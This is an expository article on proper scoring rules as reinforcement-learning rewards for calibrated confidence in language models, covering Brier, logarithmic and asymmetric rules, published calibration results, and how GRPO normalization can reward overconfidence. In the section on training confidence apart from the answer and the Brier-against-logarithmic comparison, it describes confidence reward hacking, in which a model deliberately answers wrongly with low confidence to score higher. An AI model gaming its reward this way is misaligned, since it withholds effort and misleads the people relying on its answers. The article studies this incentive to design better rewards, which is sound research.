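# Proper scoring rules as rewards for calibrated and effortful language-model answers

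## Stated confidence, calibration and proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts that gives forecasters their highest expected grade when they state the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists and statisticians have worked on such rules since 1950, at first to grade forecasts such as a 70 percent chance of rain. AI researchers now use the same formulas as training rewards for large language models. They want a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and they want that probability to be reliable enough for a doctor or a lawyer to act on. The choice of formula affects the stated probability, and it can also change how often the model is right and whether it attempts hard questions. Economists have a theory of which formulas make a forecaster work hardest.

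### The training setting and the binary reward

In the usual setting, a model receives a question, writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A checker then marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had their model put each part of its output between its own pair of tags so that a program could extract it. Their checker required an exact text match for factual questions and tested whether mathematical answers were equivalent to the reference.

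The model's stated confidence, $q$, is the number it writes. It should match the success probability, $p$, which is the probability that the answer is correct given what the model has worked out. A written answer is already right or wrong, but $p$ can still lie between 0 and 1 because, as Damani and colleagues note in a footnote, a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain about an outcome that is already fixed.

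In reinforcement learning, a reward function turns the checker's verdict on each response into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses with high rewards more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a widely used algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several responses to one question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards become less probable, so only a response's reward relative to the rest of its group matters.

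The standard reward is binary: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is still the starting point for new methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026), a recent attempt to calibrate reasoning models. Its weakness is easy to see from the expected reward, which is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p.$$

The reward does not depend on the stated confidence $q$. A model that writes 0.99 beside an answer with a 50% chance of being correct receives the same reward as if it had written 0.5, so the reward gives no incentive to state confidence accurately.

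The same formula makes guessing worthwhile. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0 unless the developer adds a separate reward for it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) lists this incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of the binary reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects the incentive with high rates of hallucination (fluent false statements), citing earlier work by Kalai and colleagues.

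### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination both make a stated confidence useful. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the model is correct, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first. Damani and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

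$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no separation.

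The mean Brier score is the average of $(q-a)^2$ over all answers, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In this form, lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. For answers with the same confidence $q$, of which a share $A$ are correct, the mean Brier score is $(q-A)^2 + A(1-A)$. The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second term shrinks as the group becomes nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, which happens only if the confidence separates the answers well.

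Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 63 right. Four ways of stating confidence on those same answers give very different figures:

| What the model writes | ECE | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 every time | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.63 every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.91 when wrong | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 when right, 0 when wrong | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

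A model that always writes its average accuracy has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. A weather forecast that repeats the historical rainfall rate every day has the same problem. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such forecasts "calibrated by construction" but say they often lack sharpness, meaning they don't strongly favor particular outcomes. The model that writes 0.99 and 0.91 is far too confident, but a user who noticed the pattern could use its numbers to tell every right answer from every wrong one.

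The top row resembles a real result. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. After training with the binary reward, it answered 63.0 percent correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, an AUROC of 0.50 and a mean Brier score of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated a confidence of 1.0 would get the same ECE, AUROC and Brier score.

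The untrained model was worse calibrated on these questions, with an ECE of 0.53, but it also answered only 39.7 percent of them correctly. Most of the apparent improvement in calibration probably came from higher accuracy, because the model's confidence was already near the maximum before training. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Damani and colleagues asked the binary-reward model for a confidence only after training, which weakens this result as a test of the reward. Tan and colleagues asked for it throughout training, and a correctness-only reward still produced the most overconfident model in their comparison on a set of mathematics problems. The expected reward does not depend on $q$, so it cannot itself favour high values. More likely, models are already overconfident from earlier training and the binary reward does not correct this.

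ECE itself is an unreliable reward for correcting them. Wu (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI*, a dissertation on scoring rules, that the standard calibration errors are not truthful, meaning that a predictor can sometimes lower its expected error by reporting something other than what it believes. For example, if two answers have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, stating those numbers gives an expected ECE of 0.34, because each answer is alone in its bin and a single outcome, being 0 or 1, is never close to 0.5. Stating 0.7 for both puts them in one bin, where their errors partly cancel, and lowers the expected ECE to 0.27. The effect fades as the number of answers grows, but it favours stating the same uninformative number for every answer.

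### What makes a rule proper

A scoring rule assigns a score to each pair of stated confidence and outcome. For a single answer it consists of two functions: $S(q,1)$, the score for stating $q$ when the answer is right, and $S(q,0)$, the score for stating $q$ when it is wrong. The expected score of stating $q$ when the success probability is $p$ is

$$S(q;p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

The rule is proper if $q = p$ maximizes this expectation for every $p$. It is strictly proper if $q = p$ is the only maximizer for every $p$.

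Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, gave the first clear statement of the modern definition in 1956. Readers who compare papers should watch the sign. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better, while most recent statistical work, along with the definitions in Damani and colleagues, treats them as losses. Written as rewards, the three standard rules are:

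| Rule | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score when truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (quadratic) | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | $-p(1-p)$ |
| Logarithmic | $\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ |
| Spherical | $\dfrac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ | $\dfrac{1-q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$ | $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$ |

The logarithmic rule dates from a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and the spherical rule comes from 1960s psychology. Brier scores range from −1 to 0 and spherical scores from 0 to 1. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, and a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 1 scores minus infinity. Gneiting and Raftery use a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the scores but makes no substantive difference.

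A reasonable-looking reward can easily fail to be proper. One example is a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $1-q$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. If the probability of being right is $p = 0.7$, honestly reporting 0.7 earns $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ on average, while reporting 1.0 earns 0.7. The expected reward is linear in $q$ and increases with $q$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so the best report is then complete certainty.

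*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) states that a binary (1-or-0) reward is not a proper scoring rule and should be expected to produce overconfidence, while Tan and colleagues class it as weakly proper. These claims are compatible because they concern different ways of expressing confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* and *SanSi* (2026) study models that spread probability over a fixed list of options. If such a model draws its answer from that distribution, its expected reward equals the probability it gave to the correct option, which is again a straight line. As *SanSi* puts it, "such a reward trains the answer, not the probability". When a model instead writes its confidence as a separate number, the reward ignores that number, so every report earns the same expected reward. The true probability therefore ties for best with every other report, which makes the binary reward proper but not strictly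 proper.

### The expected-score curve and the cost of a wrong report

For every strictly proper rule, the expected score of a truthful report, $G(p) = S(p;p)$, is a strictly convex function of $p$. Comparing the curves of $G$ is the easiest way to compare the rules. For the Brier rule, the curve is zero at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ and falls to −0.25 at $p = 0.5$.

Now fix a report $q$ and let $p$ vary. The expected score $S(q;p)$ is then a straight line, running from $S(q,0)$ at $p = 0$ to $S(q,1)$ at $p = 1$. The line meets the curve at $p = q$, where the report happens to be true. Under a proper rule no report can beat the truth, so the line never rises above the curve, and it must therefore be a tangent. A curve that lies on or above a tangent at each of its points is convex. The argument also runs backwards. Anyone can draw a convex curve $G$ and read a proper rule off its tangents:

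$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

Leonard Savage published this representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous form. A strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule. If part of the curve is straight, all the reports along that part share one tangent and earn the same score. For the binary reward, taken as a rule with $G(p) = p$, the whole curve is a straight line.

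The gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected reward lost by stating $q$ when the success probability is $p$. Tan and colleagues call this gap the miscalibration penalty.

$$\text{penalty}(q,p) = G(p) - \bigl[\,G(q) + G'(q)(p-q)\,\bigr]$$

Mathematicians know this gap as a Bregman divergence. For the Brier rule, $G(p) = p^2 - p$ and $G'(q) = 2q - 1$. The tangent at $q$, evaluated at $p$, is $q^2 - q + (2q-1)(p-q)$, which simplifies to $2pq - q^2 - p$. Subtracting that from $p^2 - p$ leaves $p^2 - 2pq + q^2$, or

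$$\text{penalty}_{\text{Brier}} = (q-p)^2.$$

For the logarithmic rule, the tangent is just the expected score $p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and the gap is

$$\text{penalty}_{\text{log}} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

### One answer under three rules

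Take an answer with a success probability of 0.7. Under the Brier rule, an honest report scores −0.09 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong, which averages to −0.21. Stating 0.9 scores −0.01 or −0.81, for an average of −0.25. Stating 0.5 scores −0.25 either way. Both mistakes cost 0.04. The other two rules price them differently:

| Rule | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 | Ratio |
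|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| Logarithmic | 0.154 | 0.082 | 1.9 |
| Spherical | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.6 |

Only the ratios in the last column allow a fair comparison between rules, because rescaling a rule doesn't change them. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant leaves it proper and changes every penalty in proportion, so comparing 0.154 with 0.040 doesn't show whether the logarithmic rule is stricter. The logarithmic rule penalizes overstating by 0.2 nearly twice as much as understating by 0.2, while the spherical rule penalizes overstating less. Savage showed that the penalty stays the same when $p$ and $q$ are swapped only if it is a multiple of the squared difference, so this symmetry distinguishes the Brier rule from every other strictly proper rule.

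The logarithmic rule heavily penalizes inaccurate reports near 0 or 1, whether they overstate or understate the chance of success. At a success probability of 0.3, for example, stating 0.1 lowers the expected score more than stating 0.5 does. At $p = 0.7$, stating 0.99 lowers the expected score by 0.78 under the logarithmic rule, about five times the loss from stating 0.9. Under the Brier rule, the loss only about doubles, to 0.084.

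The curvature of $G$ explains the pattern. Suppose many users each act on an answer only if its stated confidence reaches a personal threshold $t$. A model that states 0.9 instead of 0.7 misleads the users whose thresholds lie between the two, and a user with threshold $t$ loses $t - 0.7$ on average by acting. The miscalibration penalty is the sum of these losses over the misled users, with each threshold weighted by the second derivative $G''(t)$. Gneiting and Raftery credit the general result to Mark Schervish, who published it in 1989. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule has weight $1/(t(1-t))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. The spherical rule puts its greatest weight at 0.5.

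All strictly proper rules share the same best report, so a model that could always write $q = p$ would write the same numbers under all three. The rules differ in how heavily they penalise each error, which matters for any model that still makes errors. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In the table, for example, a model that writes 0.9 and one that writes 0.5 have the same expected score under the Brier rule, but the second does better under the logarithmic rule and the first does better under the spherical rule.

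Forecasting theory allows one more change to a scoring rule, which is to add a term that depends only on the outcome. This does not change the best report, and statisticians treat the two versions as equivalent because a weather forecaster cannot influence the rain. A language model, however, can influence the outcome, because it produces the answer that the checker marks. A bonus for being right does not change the best confidence to state for any given answer, but it can therefore change which answer is best to give. Damani and colleagues add this bonus to the Brier score in their reward.

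## How the shape of the rule changes measured calibration

Damani and colleagues call training with their combined reward RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, a response earns

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. Researchers have since tried logarithmic rewards, lopsided rewards and rewards with a second confidence term, and some used RLCR as a baseline.

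### Results with the Brier reward

The RLCR model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes what could be wrong with it, and then states its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once through the 20,000 altered HotpotQA questions, sampling 32 responses to each. They trained a second copy on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics collection, using only problems with numerical answers so that the checker would rarely make mistakes. They tested each model on questions similar to its training data and on unfamiliar datasets, including ones covering trivia, graduate-level science and common sense.

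The toughest competitor was a pair of models. One was the model trained with the binary reward. The other was a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that read the question and the first model's response and predicted whether the answer was right. This setup costs roughly twice as much to run. Damani and colleagues trained one classifier with the logarithmic rule and another with the Brier rule. The models trained on HotpotQA scored as follows:

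| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, logarithmic classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Binary reward, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
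| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of that improvement came from removing overconfidence. A model with 62.1 percent accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have a mean Brier score of 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, only slightly better, while the binary-reward model scored 0.37. RLCR's stated confidences did cover the whole range, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, while nearly all of the binary-reward model's were above 0.9.

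The binary-reward model's token probabilities also carried more information about its reliability than its written confidence did. When Damani and colleagues used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence, it was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC of 0.72 was the highest on HotpotQA.

On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, which was seven times its error on HotpotQA but less than half the binary-reward model's error. Calibration varied widely between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90 percent right, the binary-reward model looked well calibrated because it always stated a confidence of 85 to 100 percent.

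The classifiers did better on mathematics:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Binary reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Binary reward, logarithmic classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Binary reward, Brier classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
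| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On mathematics, both classifiers matched RLCR's calibration error and separated right from wrong answers much better than RLCR did. Someone who needs confidence estimates for only one kind of problem, and can run a second model, has little reason to prefer plain RLCR. But on unfamiliar tasks, RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC and a lower calibration error than either classifier.

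RLCR's analyses of mathematical answers rarely mentioned specific steps of the solution, so Damani and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. RLCR then matched the classifiers' AUROC, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8 percent. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number between the answer tags. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8 percent.

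The improvement also appeared in other models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.38 with the binary reward and 0.09 with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the error fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23. Switching rewards changed each model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Better calibration is useful when a model answers the same question several times. Damani and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence and got higher accuracy than with a plain majority vote. They also checked whether the confidences for competing answers to a question added up to about 1, as they should if only one answer can be right. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was still too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

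### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR differs from ordinary training in its reward and in its prompt, which asks for an analysis of uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the two by adding the analysis to the binary-reward model at test time and removing it from the RLCR model:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | ECE | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, no analysis | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
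| Binary reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward accounted for most of the difference in calibration error. RLCR had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, while adding the analysis to the binary-reward model reduced its error only to 0.34. This test can't show how a model would do if it never wrote analyses during training, because the RLCR model wrote them during training and skipped them only at test time.

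Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers to predict correctness from RLCR's responses, with the stated confidence deleted, and compared them with classifiers trained on the binary-reward model's responses. The analyses helped small classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well without them, probably because it could find a solution's weak points on its own.

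### Training confidence apart from the answer

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule to train a model to state its confidence. The paper compares confidence to a bet, in which higher confidence wins more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. The model first answers a question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The answer is treated as a fixed part of the input, so training adjusts only how the model produces that number. This removes the incentive for confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states low confidence in it because an accurate forecast of failure gets a high score. It also means that the training is not meant to improve the answers.

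The logarithm of zero is undefined, so they clip the confidence to between a small constant $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, then rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1. Clipping affects which number the model should choose. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, for example, stating 0 rather than 1 out of 10 gives a higher expected reward only if the success probability is below about 2 percent. Under the Brier rule the threshold is 5 percent, halfway between the two stated values. Tan and colleagues prove that under a proper rule the best answer is always one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability, but not necessarily the nearer one.

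Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO. Before training, the model answered about 63 percent of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. The best training-free method sampled several answers and used their agreement as the confidence. It reached an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.82 but took much more computation to run. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improved calibration, and that the improvement carried over to commonsense and medical questions without further training. These results don't show whether their logarithmic rule is better than RLCR's Brier rule, because the two projects used different models, questions, confidence scales and algorithms.

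Damani and colleagues tested the same separation with the Brier rule by starting from the binary-reward model and training only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0 percent and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The mean Brier score was 0.24, the same as a model would get by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, so this model had learned little about which answers were likely to be wrong. Damani and colleagues suggest that the binary-reward model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other.

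ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, does without reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues describe its objective as a discretized Brier loss for supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training in which a model learns directly from labelled examples. If the model gives probability $\pi_i$ to writing the confidence $i/100$, a loss of this kind is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - a\right)^2.$$

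The average loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the value of $i/100$ closest to $p$. Training can compute this loss for all 101 values at once, whereas reinforcement learning gets feedback only on the values the model writes. The drawback is that, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, accuracy is secondary.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

*RL-ARC* extends RLCR's reward by having the model state its confidence $r$ that its reasoning is sound, as well as its confidence $q$ that its answer is right. For a right answer, the reward subtracts $\lambda_{+}(q-r)^2$, which discourages high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning. For a wrong answer, it subtracts $\lambda_{-}r^2$. The weights $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ set the strength of each penalty.

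With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.18 on mathematical tests and 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR. It also recovered most of the two percentage points of accuracy that RLCR lost relative to the binary reward in these tests. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC's ECE was only 0.01 lower than RLCR's on mathematics, but on unfamiliar tasks it was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR.

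The extra penalties make the reward improper. When both have the same strength $\lambda$, setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives a best answer confidence of

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a success probability of 0.7, the model should state 0.58. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so rewarding understatement can lower their calibration error even though the understated probability is inaccurate.

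The ablation complicates this explanation. With only the penalty for wrong answers, the best policy is to state $r = 0$ and $q = p$, so the ideal answer confidence is the same as in RLCR. Yet that version had the lowest error on unfamiliar tasks, 0.15, compared with 0.20 for RLCR and 0.21 for the version with only the penalty for right answers. This may be because a model that learns to doubt its reasoning also becomes more cautious about its answer, even where the formula doesn't require it.

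### Brier against logarithmic

Damani and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by retraining RLCR with the logarithmic rule instead of the Brier rule and changing nothing else. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version answered 59.5 percent of questions correctly with an ECE of 0.07, while the Brier version answered 62.1 percent correctly with an ECE of 0.03. On unfamiliar tasks, both had an ECE of 0.21, and the logarithmic version's accuracy was again 2.6 points lower. These differences are small, and each HotpotQA accuracy figure has a standard error of at least 1.5 points because the test had at most 1,000 questions.

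Neither the logarithmic nor the Brier rule was consistently better for their classifiers. The two classifiers performed almost equally well on the tasks they had trained for. On unfamiliar tasks, the logarithmic classifier had lower error than the Brier classifier after training on HotpotQA, but higher error after training on mathematics.

The result also depends on the weight of the confidence score relative to the reward for being right. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. With the logarithmic score at full weight, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the success probability is below about 0.65. That version left the model with 2 percent accuracy on the hardest questions, compared with 20 percent under the Brier reward. When they cut the weight of the logarithmic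 score to about 0.19, accuracy was 21 percent. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, the reduced logarithmic rule ended two to three points above the Brier reward at every level of difficulty. At that weight, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 for an answer with a success probability of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.029, compared with 0.040 under the Brier rule.

### Rules that tolerate one kind of error

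The Brier rule gives the same penalty for overstating and understating the success probability by a given amount. Tan and colleagues designed rules that penalize the two differently. They say that a rule has an overconfidence bias if, for every success probability, it penalizes overstating less than understating by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if it always penalizes overstating more. The logarithmic rule has neither bias, because the direction it penalizes more changes at a success probability of 0.5.

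Their Overconfidence-$k$ rule gives the following rewards for a right and a wrong answer:

$$\frac{(k+1)\ln(1+kq)-kq}{(k+1)\ln(k+1)-k}, \qquad \frac{\ln(1+kq)-kq}{(k+1)\ln(k+1)-k}.$$

As $k$ grows, these approach 1 and 0, the values the binary reward pays. The rule at the cautious end, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, pays $q$ for a right answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. They also define a family, Underconfidence-$k$, that lies between the Brier reward and the hybrid.

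The weights on users' thresholds explain the direction of each bias. Overstating misleads users whose thresholds lie above the true probability, and understating misleads those whose thresholds lie below it. The hybrid gives a threshold $t$ the weight $1/(1-t)$, which rises with $t$, so overstating costs more. Overconfidence-$k$ has a weight proportional to $1/(1+kt)$, which falls with $t$. For an answer with a success probability of 0.7, the costs are:

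| Rule | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.7 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.8 |
| Brier reward (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 1.7 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 2.8 |

All five rules give a reward of 1 for a right answer with full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence, so here the sizes of the penalties can be compared as well as their ratios. Overconfidence-1000 is lenient on overstatement, but its penalties are also only about a tenth as large as the Brier reward's.

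### Why strictly proper rules produce different models

The ideal report is the same under all five rules, but real models fall short of it, and the shape of the rule affects which mistakes remain.

A model may be unable to make fine distinctions in confidence. Suppose a third of its answers have a success probability of 0.55, a third 0.80 and a third 0.99, but it can only learn two levels of confidence. Under any proper rule, it should give answers that share a level their average success probability, because the expected score is linear in $p$. Which answers should share a level depends on the rule. Under the Brier rule, merging the top two groups lowers the expected score by 0.009 per merged answer, against 0.016 for the bottom two, so the model should write 0.55 and 0.895. Under the logarithmic rule, merging the bottom two lowers it by 0.036, against 0.058 for the top two, so the model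 should write 0.675 and 0.99. Both models would be perfectly calibrated, but they would help different users, because the first separates out the least reliable answers and the second the most reliable.

Stated confidence is also noisy. When Damani and colleagues had their model analyse the same answer 16 times, the confidence varied, usually by a small amount. Suppose the stated confidence is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the model's target, and the success probability is 0.7. The best target is still 0.70 under the Brier rule, but it is 0.67 under the hybrid, which penalizes accidental overstatement heavily, and 0.71 under Overconfidence-4.

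Training also stops before a model reaches the optimum. As the stated confidence $q$ rises, the expected reward changes at the rate $(p-q)\,G''(q)$. If a model states 0.95 when its success probability is 0.5, the expected reward falls at a rate of 0.9 under the Brier reward, 9 under the hybrid, and 0.08 under Overconfidence-1000. A model that starts out overconfident may therefore stay that way under Overconfidence-1000 because the correction is weak compared with the reward for being right.

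### Measured biases

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each rule on four datasets, and ran fewer experiments with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. They measured bias as accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative number means overconfidence. On Big-Math, Overconfidence-1000 produced a model only slightly less overconfident than the correctness-only reward did. The Brier reward and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The other datasets and models showed a similar trend, with less overconfidence under rules toward the cautious end of the spectrum.

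Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K was the exception. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a high rate of responses in an invalid format, which affected accuracy and therefore the measured bias. They also evaluated only two responses per question in that case, compared with 16 in the others.

The trend supports their prediction about the order of the rules, but it doesn't show that asymmetry is the cause. Moving from Overconfidence-1000 to the hybrid increases the penalty for overstatement relative to understatement, but it also makes the overstatement penalty itself about 30 times larger in the example above. Either change could reduce overconfidence. A fairer test would compare rules that penalize overstatement more with rules that penalize understatement more, while keeping the penalties similar in size.

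The hybrid, the most cautious rule, may also reduce accuracy. On most datasets, accuracy under the hybrid was within about two percentage points of accuracy under the Brier reward. But on DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B got 33, 23 and 29 percent of the easy, medium and hard problems right under the hybrid, compared with 51, 38 and 40 percent under the Brier reward. Under the hybrid, the expected reward for an honest report rises with the success probability, so failing on purpose doesn't pay and confidence reward hacking doesn't explain the drop. One possible cause is the size of the hybrid's penalties. On the confidence scale that Tan and colleagues used, a wrong answer with the highest confidence earns about −4.3, while a right answer never earns more than 1, so a model that starts out overconfident on hard problems receives very large penalties early in training.

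## What the training algorithm does to the rule

Under a proper rule, truthful confidence earns the highest expected reward. Instead of computing that expectation, the training algorithm samples a few responses, scores each against a single outcome, rescales the scores and updates the model's weights. RLCR's low calibration errors show that this process can preserve the incentive for truthful confidence, but one common way of rescaling the scores can reverse that incentive.

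### How dividing by the standard deviation rewards overconfidence

A response's advantage is its reward after GRPO has subtracted the group's average and divided by the standard deviation. The division does the most harm when a model forecasts a random event. Suppose the model must state the probability $q$ of rain tomorrow, and the true probability $p$ is 0.7. Three responses in a group state 0.7 and the fourth states 0.9. They all concern the same day, so one outcome determines all four rewards. Under the Brier rule, the advantages are:

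| | Rain (70% of the time) | No rain (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating 0.7, without division | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Stating 0.9, without division | +0.06 | −0.24 | −0.03 |
| Stating 0.7, with division | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.23 |
| Stating 0.9, with division | +1.73 | −1.73 | +0.69 |

Without the division, the honest forecasts do better on average. The overconfident forecast gains a little when it rains and loses four times as much when it doesn't. But the group's rewards are also four times as spread out on dry days, so dividing by that spread makes the loss the same size as the gain. Since it rains more often than not, GRPO reinforces the overconfident forecast.

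Changing the rule doesn't help. If all the forecasts in a group lie close together, their rewards differ in proportion to the slope of the scoring rule, and the division cancels that slope. A forecast that is $\delta$ above the group's average then has an expected advantage of about

$$(2p-1)\,\frac{\delta}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's forecasts. The scoring rule no longer appears in the formula. Whenever $p$ is above one half, a higher forecast has a higher expected advantage, all the way up to complete certainty.

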